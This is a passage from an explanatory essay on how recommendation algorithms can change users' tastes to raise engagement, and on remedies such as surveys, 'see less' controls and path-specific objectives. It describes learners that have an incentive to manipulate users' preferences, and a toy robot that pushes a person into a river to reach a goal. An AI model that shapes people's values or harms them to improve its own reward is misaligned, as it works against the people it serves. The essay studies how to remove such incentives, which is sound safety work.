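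The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without adding more content from the user's own side. Nobody used these feeds, so the study can't show how much they would have reduced engagement. The choice was also limited to about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

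Adding surveys and measures of quality to engagement predictions may do a platform little harm, and may even help it over time. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it can make people more likely to keep using the platform. That makes surveys easier for a company to adopt, but if the company sets the weight on surveys by testing which value brings people back most often, return visits become the target again.

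Surveys mainly correct for the inner conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. They reduce capture only when the platform has affected people's behaviour more than their opinions, for example by autoplaying videos. Once a feed has changed what someone values, their sincere answers reflect the change. A company could compare new users' answers with those of long-standing users who joined with similar tastes, though other platforms would have influenced both groups.

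### Giving people controls

Buttons such as "see less like this" let people correct a feed without waiting for a survey. According to Cunningham and colleagues, few people use them, but the choices of those who do agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Low use limits how much engagement the platform loses, but it also means the data come mostly from an unusual minority.

Without such a button, correcting a feed can take a lot of self-denial. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working but is easily drawn to a favourite singer. If the singer holds their attention for 60 minutes at a time and calm music for 20, a service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless the person refuses more than two times in three. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better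 recommendations later, so only people who plan far enough ahead will do it.

Shirali proves that a small signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else for the user, can greatly shorten the planning users need to do. They can then listen to the singer today and still tell the service they would prefer something else. The result is theoretical and assumes that people's interests stay fixed during a session, so it concerns inconsistent preferences more than capture.

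Controls can also be captured, because the algorithm can influence how people use them. Following an account is a control, for example, and X's algorithm influenced whom people followed. A "see less" button is harder to influence, but people can use it only on things the feed has already shown them.

### Leaving out the route through changed users

All these signals still give a far-sighted learner an incentive to change people, since someone with altered tastes may click more, give more favourable survey answers and use fewer controls. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove that incentive from the objective. They call a part of the world, such as users' tastes, "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. Their objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part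 developed as it would have under some default action.

They illustrate this with a robot that gets 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point for reaching it by a long path, because the ice cream melts on the way. A person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river. The new objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this objective could respond to a new interest in cooking but would have no incentive to create one.

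Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions in the toy news feed from the work on hidden incentives. One froze users' interests, one predicted how they would develop under random recommendations, and one assumed that each user's favourite topic would slowly become more appealing. All three slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed it at first but led to more change in the end. Interests shifted even when the recommendations were completely random, so a feed can still change people by accident after the incentive to change them is removed.

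A platform can't observe how people would react to a new feed if they kept the tastes they would have had under the old one. Over more than one step, the platform generally can't estimate this from experiments alone, so it needs a simulation or extra assumptions.

This objective keeps the matching term from the earlier formula for engagement and drops the shaping term, which makes it a remedy for active capture. Its effect on passive capture depends on whose tastes the company holds fixed. If the two-topic feed starts with an even mix, a learner that uses present tastes adds more B, while one that uses the original audience's tastes removes B until none is left. The feed without B would get about a third fewer clicks per item than an all-B feed. To use the original audience's tastes, the company would also need a record of what its users liked before they joined, which few platforms are likely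 to have.
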